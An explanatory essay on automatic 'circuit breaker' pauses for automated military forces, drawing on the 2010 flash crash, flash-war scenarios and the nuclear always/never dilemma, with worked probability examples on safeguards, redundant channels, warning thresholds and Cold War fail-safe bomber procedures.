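# The Always/Never Dilemma and Automatic Pauses for Military Forces

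## Machine-speed forces and the proposal for automatic pauses

An automatic pause, or circuit breaker, suspends some or all automated military action when a preset condition is met, without waiting for a human order. Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers since 1988 to stop trading when prices fall too far. Military officers and defence analysts now ask whether armed forces need something similar, because weapons and the software that helps direct them increasingly act faster than people can supervise.

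Suppose that two navies patrol the same strait, each with armed drones and automated missile defences. A drone on one side fires, or seems to fire, and within seconds the two systems are trading shots that no commander ordered. One side has a built-in mechanism that would halt its own attacks at this point. Stopping may prevent a war if the exchange began with a sensor fault, but if the attack was real, that side will have stopped shooting back when it most needed to fight. Nuclear planners call a version of this problem the always/never dilemma, the conflict between guaranteeing that a force acts on every proper order and that it never acts without one.

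### What machines already do on their own

Weapons that choose and hit targets without a human decision on each shot have existed for decades. An April 2026 paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, lists as examples the Phalanx gun that defends ships at close range, the Navy's Aegis combat system, the Army's Patriot air and missile defence system, and Harpy-class loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025 that a ship's crew switches its defences into an automated mode when missiles may be on the way. The system then detects incoming threats and shoots them down by itself.

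Militaries have seldom used these modes in combat, and accidents have occurred. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, wrote in the think tank's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that people were "in the loop" both times but did not understand what the system was doing. After the second incident the US military in effect took the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. This was a kind of pause, but people ordered it, and it lasted far longer than a stock exchange would halt trading.

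Attack is less automated than defence. When Scharre spoke to 80,000 Hours, tens of thousands of drones were flying over the front lines in Ukraine, but people steered most of them remotely, and the drones did not coordinate with one another. He expects it to be decades before coordinated swarms operate on both sides of a front. Target-finding software has advanced faster. The Pentagon's Maven system uses machine learning to pick out objects of interest in drone footage, and people decide whether to strike. ARI, citing press reports on the 2026 war with Iran, describes AI-assisted targeting at a tempo that human staffs could not have sustained alone, and doubts that analysts had the capacity to check the software's recommendations.

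In computer networks, machines already act faster than people. Malware copies itself between systems without human direction, and defenders have to automate their responses. The Russian NotPetya worm of 2017 spread far beyond its Ukrainian targets and did $10 billion of damage. Stuxnet, the cyberweapon aimed at Iranian centrifuges, also spread beyond its target, to computers in 150 countries, but safeguards written by its makers kept it from doing harm there. CNAS contrasts the two cases, which offer some evidence that limits set in advance can still work after people lose track of a weapon.

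Speed, competition and jamming all push people out of decisions. A ship's crew cannot assess several missiles arriving from different directions in the time available. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its rivals handed decisions to machines that decided badly but faster. A drone that has lost its link to an operator because of jamming must either carry on alone or do nothing. Even where a person remains in the chain, a short deadline and a habit of trusting the machine can turn approval into a formality. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Its draft rule exempts time-critical defences and lets operational commanders grant waivers. Some such exemption is hard to avoid, but it leaves out the fastest exchanges, which an automatic pause is meant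 to address.

### The flash crash and the market's circuit breakers

The idea of a military circuit breaker comes from the US stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Share prices were already down that day, partly because of worries about Greece, when a mutual fund group started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500 share index. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account by the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to that account, the program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster when other traders traded more.

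By 2:45:28 buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, according to Senate testimony by Duffy (2010), executive chairman of CME Group, which runs the futures exchange. Then a safeguard called Stop Logic halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. When the market reopened, the price rose by more than 40 points in three minutes. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with giving buyers time to come back, and although the company was praising its own product, the timing supports its claim.

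The pause applied only to futures. Stocks kept falling, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average reached its low at 2:47 p.m., 9.16% below the previous day's close, as the SEC's chairman told the Senate two weeks later (Schapiro (2010), in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*). One share that had opened above $40 sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled trades in 326 securities. There was no market-wide halt because the rules required one only after a 10% fall.

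Kirilenko and colleagues examined transaction records for every account in the E-mini market on that day and the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders, firms whose algorithms buy and sell within milliseconds, did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell, though many retellings blame them for the crash. For the military analogy, this is if anything more worrying than a malfunction, because the market collapsed while the most active programs were behaving as usual.

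Market-wide circuit breakers had existed since October 1988, a year after the Black Monday crash, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading* lists the halt lengths in force in 2010, which dated from 1998. In May 2012 the SEC approved tighter triggers and shorter halts, which its *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* explains to investors.

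| Market-wide rules | Index | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force in May 2010 | Dow Jones Industrial Average | 10% fall: one hour | 20% fall: two hours | 30% fall: rest of the day |
| Approved in May 2012 | S&P 500 | 7% fall: 15 minutes | 13% fall: 15 minutes | 20% fall: rest of the day |

Both sets of rules treat late-afternoon falls differently from earlier ones. Under the current rules, a Level 1 or Level 2 fall at or after 3:25 p.m. does not halt trading. JD Supra notes that the revised breakers stopped trading on 9 March 2020, during the sell-off at the start of the pandemic.

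Regulators also added breakers for single stocks. From June 2010, a move of 10% within five minutes stopped trading in a stock for five minutes on every US exchange. A single erroneous trade could trigger this first version, so regulators replaced it with "limit up-limit down", which blocks trades outside a band around the stock's average price over the preceding five minutes. For most large stocks the band is 5% either way, and trading pauses for five minutes only if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. Regulators could correct their mistake because markets gave them so much experience to learn from. Schapiro's staff had records of more than 17 million trades from one hour of that afternoon, but nobody has comparable data on clashes between automated forces.

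### From flash crash to flash war

A flash war is fighting that starts or escalates through the interaction of automated systems before people can intervene. An early version of the argument appeared in Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* in April 2015. The article opened with the example of a fly genetics textbook that two Amazon booksellers had priced by algorithm. One always charged 1.27059 times the other's price, and the other always charged 0.9983 times the first's, so each full round multiplied the price by about 1.268. At that rate, a $100 book passes $23 million in 52 rounds, and the real one reached $23.6 million. Each rule made some sense for its owner, but the interaction between them produced an absurd price.

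The article then applied the loop to cyber conflict. In its example, Country A breaks into Country B's networks to steal information. B's defences trace the intrusion and attack A's systems, and A's defences respond. As the attacks mount, they cross preset thresholds that extend the retaliation to new networks. A person who notices in time can stop one side's attacks, but whichever side stops first is left exposed to the other's. Such "hacking back" was not US policy in 2015, though it was technically feasible.

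In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), Scharre pointed out that regulators had installed circuit breakers in financial markets to guard against flash crashes, but that battlefields have none. Seven years later he told 80,000 Hours, "There's no good way to do that in warfare." His interviewer, Rodriguez, nevertheless lists circuit breakers among the policies he favours, and says he considers a complete ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic. She also reports his view that the danger will come soonest in cyberspace, where logistics do not slow anyone down.

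A flash war may not require fully autonomous weapons. Three US officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), wrote a fictional history in which American and Chinese leaders authorize a limited nuclear exchange in the western Pacific. Neither side in the story has deployed such weapons, and afterwards nobody is sure what caused the war. The story is not evidence that a flash war is likely, and no real one is on record. Concern about one rests on the market analogy and on the logic of feedback loops, which is sound within limits. Two systems that each respond a little more strongly than the other's last move will escalate until something outside the loop stops them.

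### The Brown, Gould and Hamilton proposal

The fullest proposal for automatic pauses is *Preventing a flash war*, published by the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. It was written by Kyle Brown, an infantry battalion commander; Julian Gould, a mathematician; and Jesse Hamilton, a military ethics lecturer and former bond trader. They argue that if designers build a military AI system to maximize the chance of winning, escalation may look like the best next move in battle after battle, much as selling looks best to each investor in a falling market. They do not trust human oversight to catch this. A commander who learns from a machine that Russian tanks are crossing into the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land between Poland and Lithuania, has minutes to respond and no time to verify the report, and will probably do what the machine suggests.

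The three authors propose that analysts combine the growth in the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use into a single "escalation metric". They describe two different breakers based on this metric. In one place the breaker trips when the intensity of the conflict passes a set level, and in another it trips when the situation escalates too rapidly. If E(t) is the metric at time t, the first trips when E(t) exceeds some limit L, and the second trips when E(t) − E(t − w), the rise over a recent window of length w, exceeds some limit R. A slow build-up to a large war would trip only the first, while a sudden skirmish between a few ships might trip only the second. Stock markets use both kinds, measuring the whole market against the previous day's close and single stocks against the last five minutes. The second kind matters more for a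 flash war. The proposal gives no numbers for either.

Once tripped, the breaker would act on all autonomous weapons and AI decision-support systems at once, temporarily pausing or scaling back offensive action. Surveillance, reconnaissance and target acquisition would keep running so that commanders could follow events while they decided what to do. An arms treaty would require every party to build the mechanism into its AI systems, and the authors cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as proof that states can cooperate on such matters. In the meantime, they want the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to simulate escalation and test breakers against it. They grant that a pause could favour an aggressor who stays below the threshold.

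They also concede a deeper difference between markets and war. When an exchange triggers its circuit breaker, every trader must stop, but no one can force two warring states to stop. A treaty puts a separate switch inside each force and relies on each government to leave it connected, without giving anyone the power to halt both sides.

The flash crash gives some indication of what happens when only some parties slow down. In 2010, the New York Stock Exchange had a rule that switched a stock from automated to manual trading after a sharp price change, but other exchanges had no equivalent and kept trading. Some observers told the SEC that orders went to the faster exchanges and worsened the shortage of buyers. Others thought the slowdown had drawn buyers in, and Schapiro left the question open. The remedy was a uniform pause across all exchanges, which a regulator could approve and enforce.

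Automatic pauses suit markets better than military forces for two further reasons. A share price is a single public number, so everyone can see whether it has crossed the threshold. Two enemies would each compute the escalation metric from their own sensors, and in the first seconds of a clash they could easily disagree about who had fired and how much. Exchanges can also cancel bad trades the same evening, but militaries cannot reverse the sinking of a ship.

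States have no authority above them, so they restrain one another largely through deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by making the attacker expect to come out worse for it. Deterrence by denial makes the attack likely to fail. The navy in the strait, for example, has defences that can shoot down most of what the other side can launch. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm afterwards, such as a strike on the attacker's home port. Either way, the threat needs credibility, the degree to which the adversary believes the response will come. Roughly, an attacker goes ahead if p × G is greater than q × C. Here G is what a successful attack would gain, and p is the chance that it succeeds, which denial lowers. C is the harm the attacker would suffer from the threatened response, which punishment raises, and q is the threat's credibility, expressed as the attacker's own estimate of the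 chance that the response comes.

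## The always/never dilemma and its logic

A credible threat needs a force behind it that will work even in the worst conditions. For nuclear weapons, governments added an equally strict demand that none should ever go off by mistake. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, described the conflict between these demands in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a book on civilian control of US nuclear weapons. He restated it in a winter 1992/93 article, quoted in *Beyond the Rubicon* (Arceneaux 2019), writing that leaders want high assurance that the weapons "will always work when directed" and similar assurance that nobody will use them "in the absence of authorized direction".

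Feaver (2017), in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, gave senators the reasons for both the always and the never demands. If a rival believes that a clever first strike could make the US arsenal unusable, it has a strong incentive to strike first, early in a crisis. Yet a single detonation could start an escalation that threatens civilization. Measures that serve one demand can damage the other. If a president lets lower-ranking commanders decide to fire, an enemy gains less by killing the president, but the risk grows that someone confused in battle will use a weapon without permission. Feaver also warned against designs that might "fail impotent, rather than merely fail safe". When a lost message keeps a missile in its silo, the missile has failed safe if there was no attack and failed impotent if there was.

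Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, put the demands more starkly in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of organizations and nuclear accidents. In a passage reproduced in Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he wrote that commanders had been "asked to do the impossible". They had to be able to destroy an enormous variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, at any time, even after a catastrophic nuclear attack on the United States, while never having a serious accident, an accidental detonation or an unauthorized use. Feaver's "high assurance" is a matter of degree, but Sagan took "always" and "never" literally and thought that no organization could meet those demands. He judged that the US commands had done worse than people knew at the time, but better than anyone should have expected.

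Weapon designers also work to the always/never standard. The title of Sandia National Laboratories' *Always/Never*, a documentary on US weapon safety from 1945 to 1991, comes from the assurances policymakers wanted from engineers. For engineers, "never" means meeting the safety criteria in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, under which the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in any credible accident. Much less is public about "always". Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, reports that the US military tests how reliably launch orders reach crews and how reliably crews carry them out, but keeps the results secret.

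### Positive and negative control

Positive control means measures that make sure a force acts when ordered, such as duplicate radio links and launch rehearsals. Negative control means measures that prevent accidental or unauthorized use, such as coded locks and the rule that nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon.

The balance between them decides what happens when a force loses contact with its leaders. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, associates negative control with a force that fails safe, holding back without central orders. A force that favours positive control fails deadly, because the people who hold the weapons can still strike after the leadership is dead or the links are down. (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications.)

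Few states permanently favour either "always" or "never". Narang and Arceneaux both argue that every nuclear state must at some point hand usable weapons to the people who would fire them, so states differ in when they do it. A government can favour "never" in peacetime and "always" in war. However, Arceneaux (2023) points out in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that a government that switches early in a crisis does so just as uncertainty spreads and leaders become more likely to misread the other side.

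Strategic Air Command, which ran US long-range bombers and land-based missiles during the Cold War, used "positive control" in nearly the opposite sense. President Eisenhower approved a system of that name in 1958. *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001) describes how nuclear-armed bombers would take off and circle at Arctic points near Soviet territory until ordered to attack or return. In the U.S. Air Force's 1958 *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, the chief of staff promised "positive assurance" that the bombers would not go on to their targets unless specifically told to. Scholars would call this negative control, because bombers that received no order would not attack. Getting the bombers off the ground before Soviet missiles arrived also served the "always" side.

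Official use of these terms remains inconsistent. Kehler (2017), a retired general and former head of US Strategic Command, used "positive control" for the president's links to advisers and nuclear forces. In the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), "positive measures" include both measures that allow authorized use and measures that prevent unauthorized use. Readers of government documents therefore have to work out from context which half of the dilemma is meant.

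### Civilian control and the trilemma

Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, turn the always/never dilemma into a trilemma by adding a demand for civilian control far stricter than for conventional weapons. President Truman's reason for this demand appears in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing record, *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019). He said the atomic bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it wipes out women, children and unarmed people. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* argues that this solves the problem of civilian control, but precariously, since presidents may defer to military expertise.

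Either civilian control or "never" can fail without the other, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a general answers a real attack exactly as the president would have wished, but without asking. No weapon has gone off by accident and the target is the right one, but a soldier has made a decision that belonged to an elected leader. If a president orders a disastrous strike on a whim, "never" has failed but civilian control is intact.

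Strict civilian control can hurt the "always" side because, if only one person can give the order, an enemy who kills or isolates that person may leave the whole force unable to fire. It can also hurt the "never" side, because a single decision-maker may have nobody to correct a mistake. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, recalls that Richard Nixon was drinking heavily and sleeping badly in the last days of his presidency. The defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told the military not to act on White House orders, particularly nuclear ones, unless he or the secretary of state had cleared them. Schlesinger later said that he had only wanted to protect the chain of command from hotheads on the White House staff. If the first account is right, he guarded against a reckless launch by limiting an elected president's control over the weapons.

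Tight control from above can also fail because subordinates evade it. Feaver describes a "paradox of control": the more superiors restrict subordinates, even to the point of preventing them from doing their jobs, the more reason subordinates have to work around the rules. Superiors may not know about these workarounds or understand their effects, so a strict safeguard may protect less than its designers think.

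### Three ways to break "never"

The word "never" covers accidents, unauthorized use, and authorized use in response to a false alarm. Arceneaux defines accidental use as an unintended launch caused by mishandling, poor design or a similar problem. Unauthorized use happens when the people who hold a weapon fire it without political approval. They may be deliberately bypassing the chain of command, or fear that enemy troops are about to overrun them. In a false alarm, everyone follows the rules. Sensors indicate an attack that is not happening, the president believes the warning and gives a genuine order, and the crews obey it.

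Physical safeguards work well against accidents and unauthorized use. Barriers that keep stray electricity away from the detonators protect a bomb in a plane crash or lightning strike, and a coded lock can stop a thief or rogue officer. Neither helps against a false alarm, because a president who believes the warning and orders a strike will send the right code. A strike ordered by mistake would also meet the Defense Department's requirement in *Nuclear Surety* that a weapon never detonate except on an intended target with the president's authority.

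Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, once took a call in the middle of the night reporting an all-out Soviet missile attack. Burr writes that the call reported 2,200 missiles and that Carter would have had three to seven minutes to decide. Brzezinski was about to phone the president when he learned that other warning systems showed no attack. Burr dates the incident to 1980 and attributes it to a training tape in a warning computer, but Davis, drawing on material released in 2012, dates it to 9 November 1979 and attributes it to a software fault that apparently nobody could reproduce. In both accounts, a second source of information stopped the mistake from going further, and perfect locks on every US weapon would have made no difference.

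Davis thinks the US system still neglects this part of the problem. A decision to retaliate has to be legitimate, rational and well informed, but most of the effort has gone into equipment and procedures for carrying out whatever the president decides. He quotes former CIA director Michael Hayden, who said in 2016 that the system is built for speed and is "not designed to debate the decision".

### Safeguards in series and channels in parallel

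"Always" and "never" conflict because each safeguard that blocks invalid orders can also block valid ones. Suppose an order must pass three independent safeguards, each of which wrongly blocks a valid order 1% of the time and correctly blocks an invalid one 90% of the time. A valid order gets through all three with probability 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 97.0%, and an invalid one with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

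Now suppose the same order travels over three independent channels, and the weapon acts if any one of them delivers it. If each channel fails 10% of the time, all three fail together 0.1% of the time, so 99.9% of valid orders arrive. But a fault or forgery in any of the channels may also produce a false order. If the chance of this is one in 10,000 for one channel, it is almost exactly three in 10,000 for three.

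| Number of safeguards or channels | In series: valid orders passed | In series: invalid orders passed | In parallel: valid orders delivered | In parallel: chance of a spurious order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 10% | 90% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 98.0% | 1% | 99% | 2 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 97.0% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 3 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 95.1% | 0.001% | 99.999% | 5 in 10,000 |

With these numbers, each extra safeguard cuts the invalid orders tenfold and blocks only about one valid order in a hundred, which looks like a small loss. How much the loss matters depends on where the safeguards are placed. If every warhead has its own three safeguards, about 3% of the warheads will fail to respond to a valid order, and the rest will still deter. If the three safeguards all apply to the one message that leaves the president's office, there is a 3% chance that nothing launches.

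Real systems use both arrangements. Modern US safety rules require a warhead's firing system to have two independent "stronglinks", switches that open only to a unique pattern of pulses. If a flaw opens one, the other still protects the weapon. On the "always" side, aircraft can send launch commands to land-based missiles as a backup to the ground links. Hayes reports that Strategic Command grades the aircraft's radio connection to the launch sites green at 99% and red below 96%. He also shows how losses in series accumulate. If a missile works 90% of the time and its crew has an 85% chance of receiving a valid order and acting on it, the combined chance is 76.5% (0.90 × 0.85). Strategic Command tests both parts but leaves the crew's figure out of its main estimate of whether weapons will reach their targets.

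Such figures are much less reliable for war than for peace. In 2019 General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress that he had not lost contact with the nuclear force once in 27 months, but nobody was attacking the network during that time. Hayes revives a 1987 argument by Ashton Carter, later US defence secretary, that a single percentage would mean little in a nuclear war because the links would change from minute to minute as aircraft moved, batteries ran down and explosions disturbed radio signals.

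The multiplication also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If one shared fault, such as a stolen master code or a bug in common software, disables all three in 1% of cases, invalid orders get through about 1.1% of the time, 11 times as often as before. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help. Channels have the same problem if they all run through one satellite or one building. Davis therefore wants nuclear planners to worry less about cost-effectiveness and more about redundancy and "common-mode" failures, in which several parts fail together.

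### When to act on a warning

Safeguards and channels matter once somebody has given an order. Deciding whether to give it is a separate problem, and the same trade-off appears there as a choice about how much evidence to demand. Let r be the probability that an apparent attack is real. Let F be the cost of failing to act against a real attack, and W the cost of acting wrongly against a false one. Holding back risks an expected loss of r × F, and acting risks (1 − r) × W. Acting is therefore the better choice only when

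r / (1 − r) > W / F.

In words, the odds that the attack is real must exceed the harm of acting wrongly divided by the harm of failing to act. If a wrong strike would be nine times as harmful as a missed response, the odds must be better than nine to one, so r must be above 90%. If a missed response would be nine times as harmful as a wrong strike, r need only be above 10%. The threshold for a warship's missile defence is usually low, because firing at a false target wastes an interceptor, while holding fire may lose the ship. But mistakes in missile defence can still do serious harm, as when Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

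The odds of an attack after an alarm depend on what people knew beforehand as well as on the alarm itself. In an invented example, a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. An alarm is 990 times as likely on a night with an attack as on a night without one, so it multiplies the odds of an attack by 990. If the chance of an attack on a quiet night is one in a million, the odds after an alarm are still about 1,000 to one against. If a second, independent sensor with the same record also gives an alarm, the odds become roughly even, and an alarm from a third makes them about 970 to one in favour. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack that night might be one in 100, and the first alarm alone would make the odds ten to one in favour. In general, a false alarm is most dangerous in a crisis, because that is when sensible people have most reason to believe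 it.

No government can calculate r, W and F precisely for a nuclear war. The rule is useful mainly because it separates the things a government can change. Better information pushes r towards zero or one, so fewer cases fall near the threshold. F, the harm from holding back tonight, is smaller if the force can respond just as well tomorrow. W is small if the action can be undone. Burr recounts that in 1960 the planning board of the National Security Council doubted that the United States should ever launch missiles solely on a warning system's alert, since nobody could call them back. The board wanted sensors to confirm actual nuclear explosions first. Commanders could, however, send bombers into the air on a warning and recall them later.

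### How far better systems can relax the trade-off

Arceneaux's 2019 dissertation presents the strongest version of the dilemma, in which any effort to make an arsenal more reliable weakens the safeguards against unwanted use, and any effort to make it safer leaves it more exposed to a first strike. Feaver gave the Senate a weaker version. He said that measures for one side of the dilemma "can compromise" the other, and that earlier leaders had found improvements that did not make the dilemma worse. Feaver's version is correct, as the arithmetic of channels shows.

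Suppose a weapon receives its orders through one channel, which delivers 90% of valid orders and has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a spurious one. If three such channels replace it, each failing independently, and the weapon acts only when at least two agree, 97.2% of valid orders get through and the chance of a spurious one falls to about three in 100 million. The extra channels improve both delivery of valid orders and protection against spurious ones. The dilemma returns when the designer cannot afford a fourth channel and must decide how many of the three have to agree.

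| Channels that must agree, out of three | Valid orders acted on | Chance of acting on a spurious order |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99.9% | 3 in 10,000 |
| Two | 97.2% | 3 in 100 million |
| Three | 72.9% | 1 in a trillion |

Always/never is a true dilemma for a force only once its owner has made the improvements that help both goals. After that, more of one means less of the other. A government with poor sensors and fragile radio links may still have many such improvements to make. Some are expensive or heavy. The Defense Department, for example, has an explosive that is much less likely to go off in a fire or a crash, but it is too heavy for some warheads.

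Forces that can survive an attack relax the trade-off most. A state with a second-strike capability can retaliate after absorbing an enemy's first attack, so its leaders can check whether an alarm is real without making their threat less credible. Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defence secretary, wanted to resolve the dilemma this way. According to a witness whom Burr quotes, he furiously told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to avoid doing so. Narang observes that states planning to absorb a nuclear hit before retaliating often choose strong negative control, and he puts China in this group.

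Better sensors can make a mistaken launch less likely, but they also make a hasty one easier. Leaders can use the extra minutes of warning to check whether an attack is real, or to fire before the enemy's missiles arrive. US planners kept the second option open. Burr traces how infrared satellites made launch on warning more practical in the early 1970s, and shows that a specific option for it entered the US war plan in 1979.

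Davis, who worked on nuclear strategy in the Pentagon during the Cold War, argues that the United States has gained enough on the "always" side to change its priorities. By the mid-1980s, he writes, the most credible assessment was that the country could retaliate devastatingly after a Soviet first strike, though a surprise attack might make the response less coherent. Planners kept preparing to fire during an attack because they feared losing too much of the force if they waited.

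Davis would now start by assuming that a response to a surprise nuclear attack can wait for many hours. Launching under attack would be an option only during extreme alert, and never the default. A president who wanted to use nuclear weapons first would need the agreement of someone independent, such as the defence secretary or congressional leaders, unless Congress had already agreed to war. Computer aids would show the president how certain the warning was, how much devastation would follow, and the balance of surviving weapons. In the decision rule, Davis therefore puts F, the harm from holding back for a few hours, much lower than Cold War planners did.

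Davis opposes further cuts in US strategic weapons and supports modernizing them, which makes his case for patience harder to dismiss as wishful. He presents it as a think piece that he might revise after a full study. At the 2017 hearing, Kehler agreed that leaders would have longer to decide in many of the likelier nuclear scenarios. But he pointed out that Russia can still launch a massive attack at short notice, and urged Congress to consider how any change in command procedures would affect deterrence. The disagreement is about how many weapons and communication links would survive such an attack, and the data that would settle it are secret.

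The argument for waiting also depends on a large, well-protected arsenal, which few countries have. Narang suggests that Pakistan keeps tight central control in peacetime but would probably hand usable weapons to its field units early in a war with India, because it could not count on its communications surviving. If Pakistan's leaders took hours to think, as Davis wants an American president to do, their forces might lose the ability to respond in the meantime.

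## Nuclear locks and recall procedures that hold weapons back

In early 1958 the United States could not yet count on its nuclear arsenal to survive an attack. Its main nuclear force was the bombers of Strategic Air Command (SAC), and the Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile the year before. Such missiles would arrive with only minutes of warning and destroy any bombers still on the ground. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a history written for the Pentagon, describes how SAC kept about a third of its force on alert, fueled, armed and ready to take off within 15 minutes. Even so, crews might have to take off before anyone could be sure that an attack was under way.

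### Bombers that turned back unless ordered on

On 1 March 1958 the Air Force chief of staff told SAC to launch these bombers automatically in a defence emergency, under the "positive control" procedure, also called "Fail Safe". Before take-off, each crew learned a point on its route, outside enemy territory, where it had to turn for home unless it had received a coded "go" message. The chief of staff explained the order to the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the U.S. Air Force's *Launching of the Strategic Air Command Alert Force*, complaining that poor early warning, slow decisions and the lack of authority to launch had badly weakened the deterrent.

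Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* told the public about further checks. A crew that received the message had to verify it with its base, make sure it was not a decoy, and then wait for a second order confirming the first. Even after that, commanders could recall the aircraft until it dropped its bombs.

The procedure separated the decision to launch the bombers from the decision to attack. Launching them saved them from destruction on the ground without committing anyone to a war. Under the rule for acting on a warning, SAC should launch the bombers whenever the chance of a real attack is above about one in 1,000, if losing them on the ground would be 1,000 times as harmful as a wasted flight. The president could decide whether to strike while they were on their way, with much better information, because any Soviet missiles would have landed or failed to appear by the time the bombers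 reached their turning points.

The drawback was that some bombers would turn back in a real war because the message had not reached them. SAC tested the idea on 12 routes between November 1957 and January 1958. Wainstein and colleagues report that 50 of 65 missions succeeded, or 77%. They blame the failures mainly on poorly briefed crews and faults in the supporting ground facilities. In his memorandum, the chief of staff put success at 95% of the aircraft tested. The two figures may be consistent, since a mission could include several aircraft and he may have counted later tests. Even with a 77% success rate, launching on warning of an attack would send more bombers on to their targets than waiting, unless more than 77% of them could survive the attack on the ground.

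War would have strained the system more than the tests did. In 1960 the "go" message depended on four new ground radio stations, which were fixed and unprotected, and nuclear explosions could have blacked out the signal. If an attack had put all four stations off the air, every bomber would have turned back, and the force would have failed impotent, in Feaver's phrase.

SAC accepted this restraint because it had proposed the system itself. It soon wanted to keep some armed B-52s in the air around the clock, and began testing this from a base in Maine in September 1958. Bombers in the air were safer from a surprise attack but more exposed to accidents. Burr (2010) recounts that the programme ended after B-52s crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, spilling radioactive debris.

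Missiles could not use the procedure because nobody could call them back after launch. The chief of staff expected the next generation of warning radars to report false targets, and wrote that the United States "most certainly would not want to launch" its missiles on such a report. Engineers could have built the missiles to self-destruct in flight on a radio signal, as they do for test launches, but an enemy who learned the signal could have stopped the whole strike. A missile force therefore had to rely for its safety on hardened silos, hidden submarines, or a decision to fire on warning.

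### The Soviet objection

In November 1957 SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, said publicly that armed American bombers were always in the air, and Nikita Khrushchev warned that such flights could start a war by accident. In April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, took the complaint to the UN Security Council.

*Soviet Propaganda on the Nature of the Nuclear War Threat* (1958), by the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, a US agency that monitored foreign media, lists the dangers that Soviet officials raised: a pilot might misunderstand an order or lose his mind, generals might recall the planes too late, or an American bomb that exploded by accident might be mistaken for a Soviet missile. Gromyko also asked what would happen if Soviet bombers took off on false radar signals too. The two fleets would detect each other over the Arctic, and each side would naturally conclude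 that the other was attacking.

The US agency treated all this as propaganda, with some reason. In the two weeks after Gromyko's protest, Moscow broadcast 249 commentaries on the flights, only 15 of them to Soviet listeners. But his argument about the two fleets holds whatever his motives were. It describes a flash war with bombers instead of software, in which each side's procedure is fairly safe if the other side's bombers stay on the ground, but much less safe if both sides use it.

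Time reported the American answer that no bomber had ever reached its turning point in an emergency launch set off by unidentified radar signals. The same article said that the United States had put alert crews in the air during the Suez crisis of 1956 so that Soviet radar would detect them. The Soviet Union had no sure way to tell whether such flights were a precaution or a threat, and Washington had sometimes meant them as a threat.

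The UN Security Council adopted neither side's proposal in the dispute when it met on 2 May, according to the record of its *Eight Hundred and Seventeenth Meeting* (1958). Members voted ten to one for a US proposal for an international inspection zone in the Arctic, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. The Soviet resolution, which called on the United States to stop sending armed bombers towards other countries' frontiers, lost by nine votes to one, with Sweden abstaining. The US ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, said that the Soviet Union wanted American bombers on the ground as "sitting ducks" for a surprise attack.

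US officials privately worried about appearances. According to Herter in *Memorandum of Conversation Between Eisenhower and Herter*, President Eisenhower was distressed that press releases apparently approved by the Defense Department had led to the protest. The concept, however, had been public since November 1957. The CIA's *Resume of OCB Luncheon Meeting, 16 April 1958* (1958) records that someone suggested inviting Khrushchev to SAC headquarters in Omaha to see that his fears were groundless.

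### Coded locks

A recall procedure guards against a false alarm only if the crews obey it. Don Clawson, a B-52 pilot whose memoir Burr quotes, wrote that no electronic interlock stopped a crew from arming and dropping its bombs, and that the total reliance on the crews' integrity "amazes me today".

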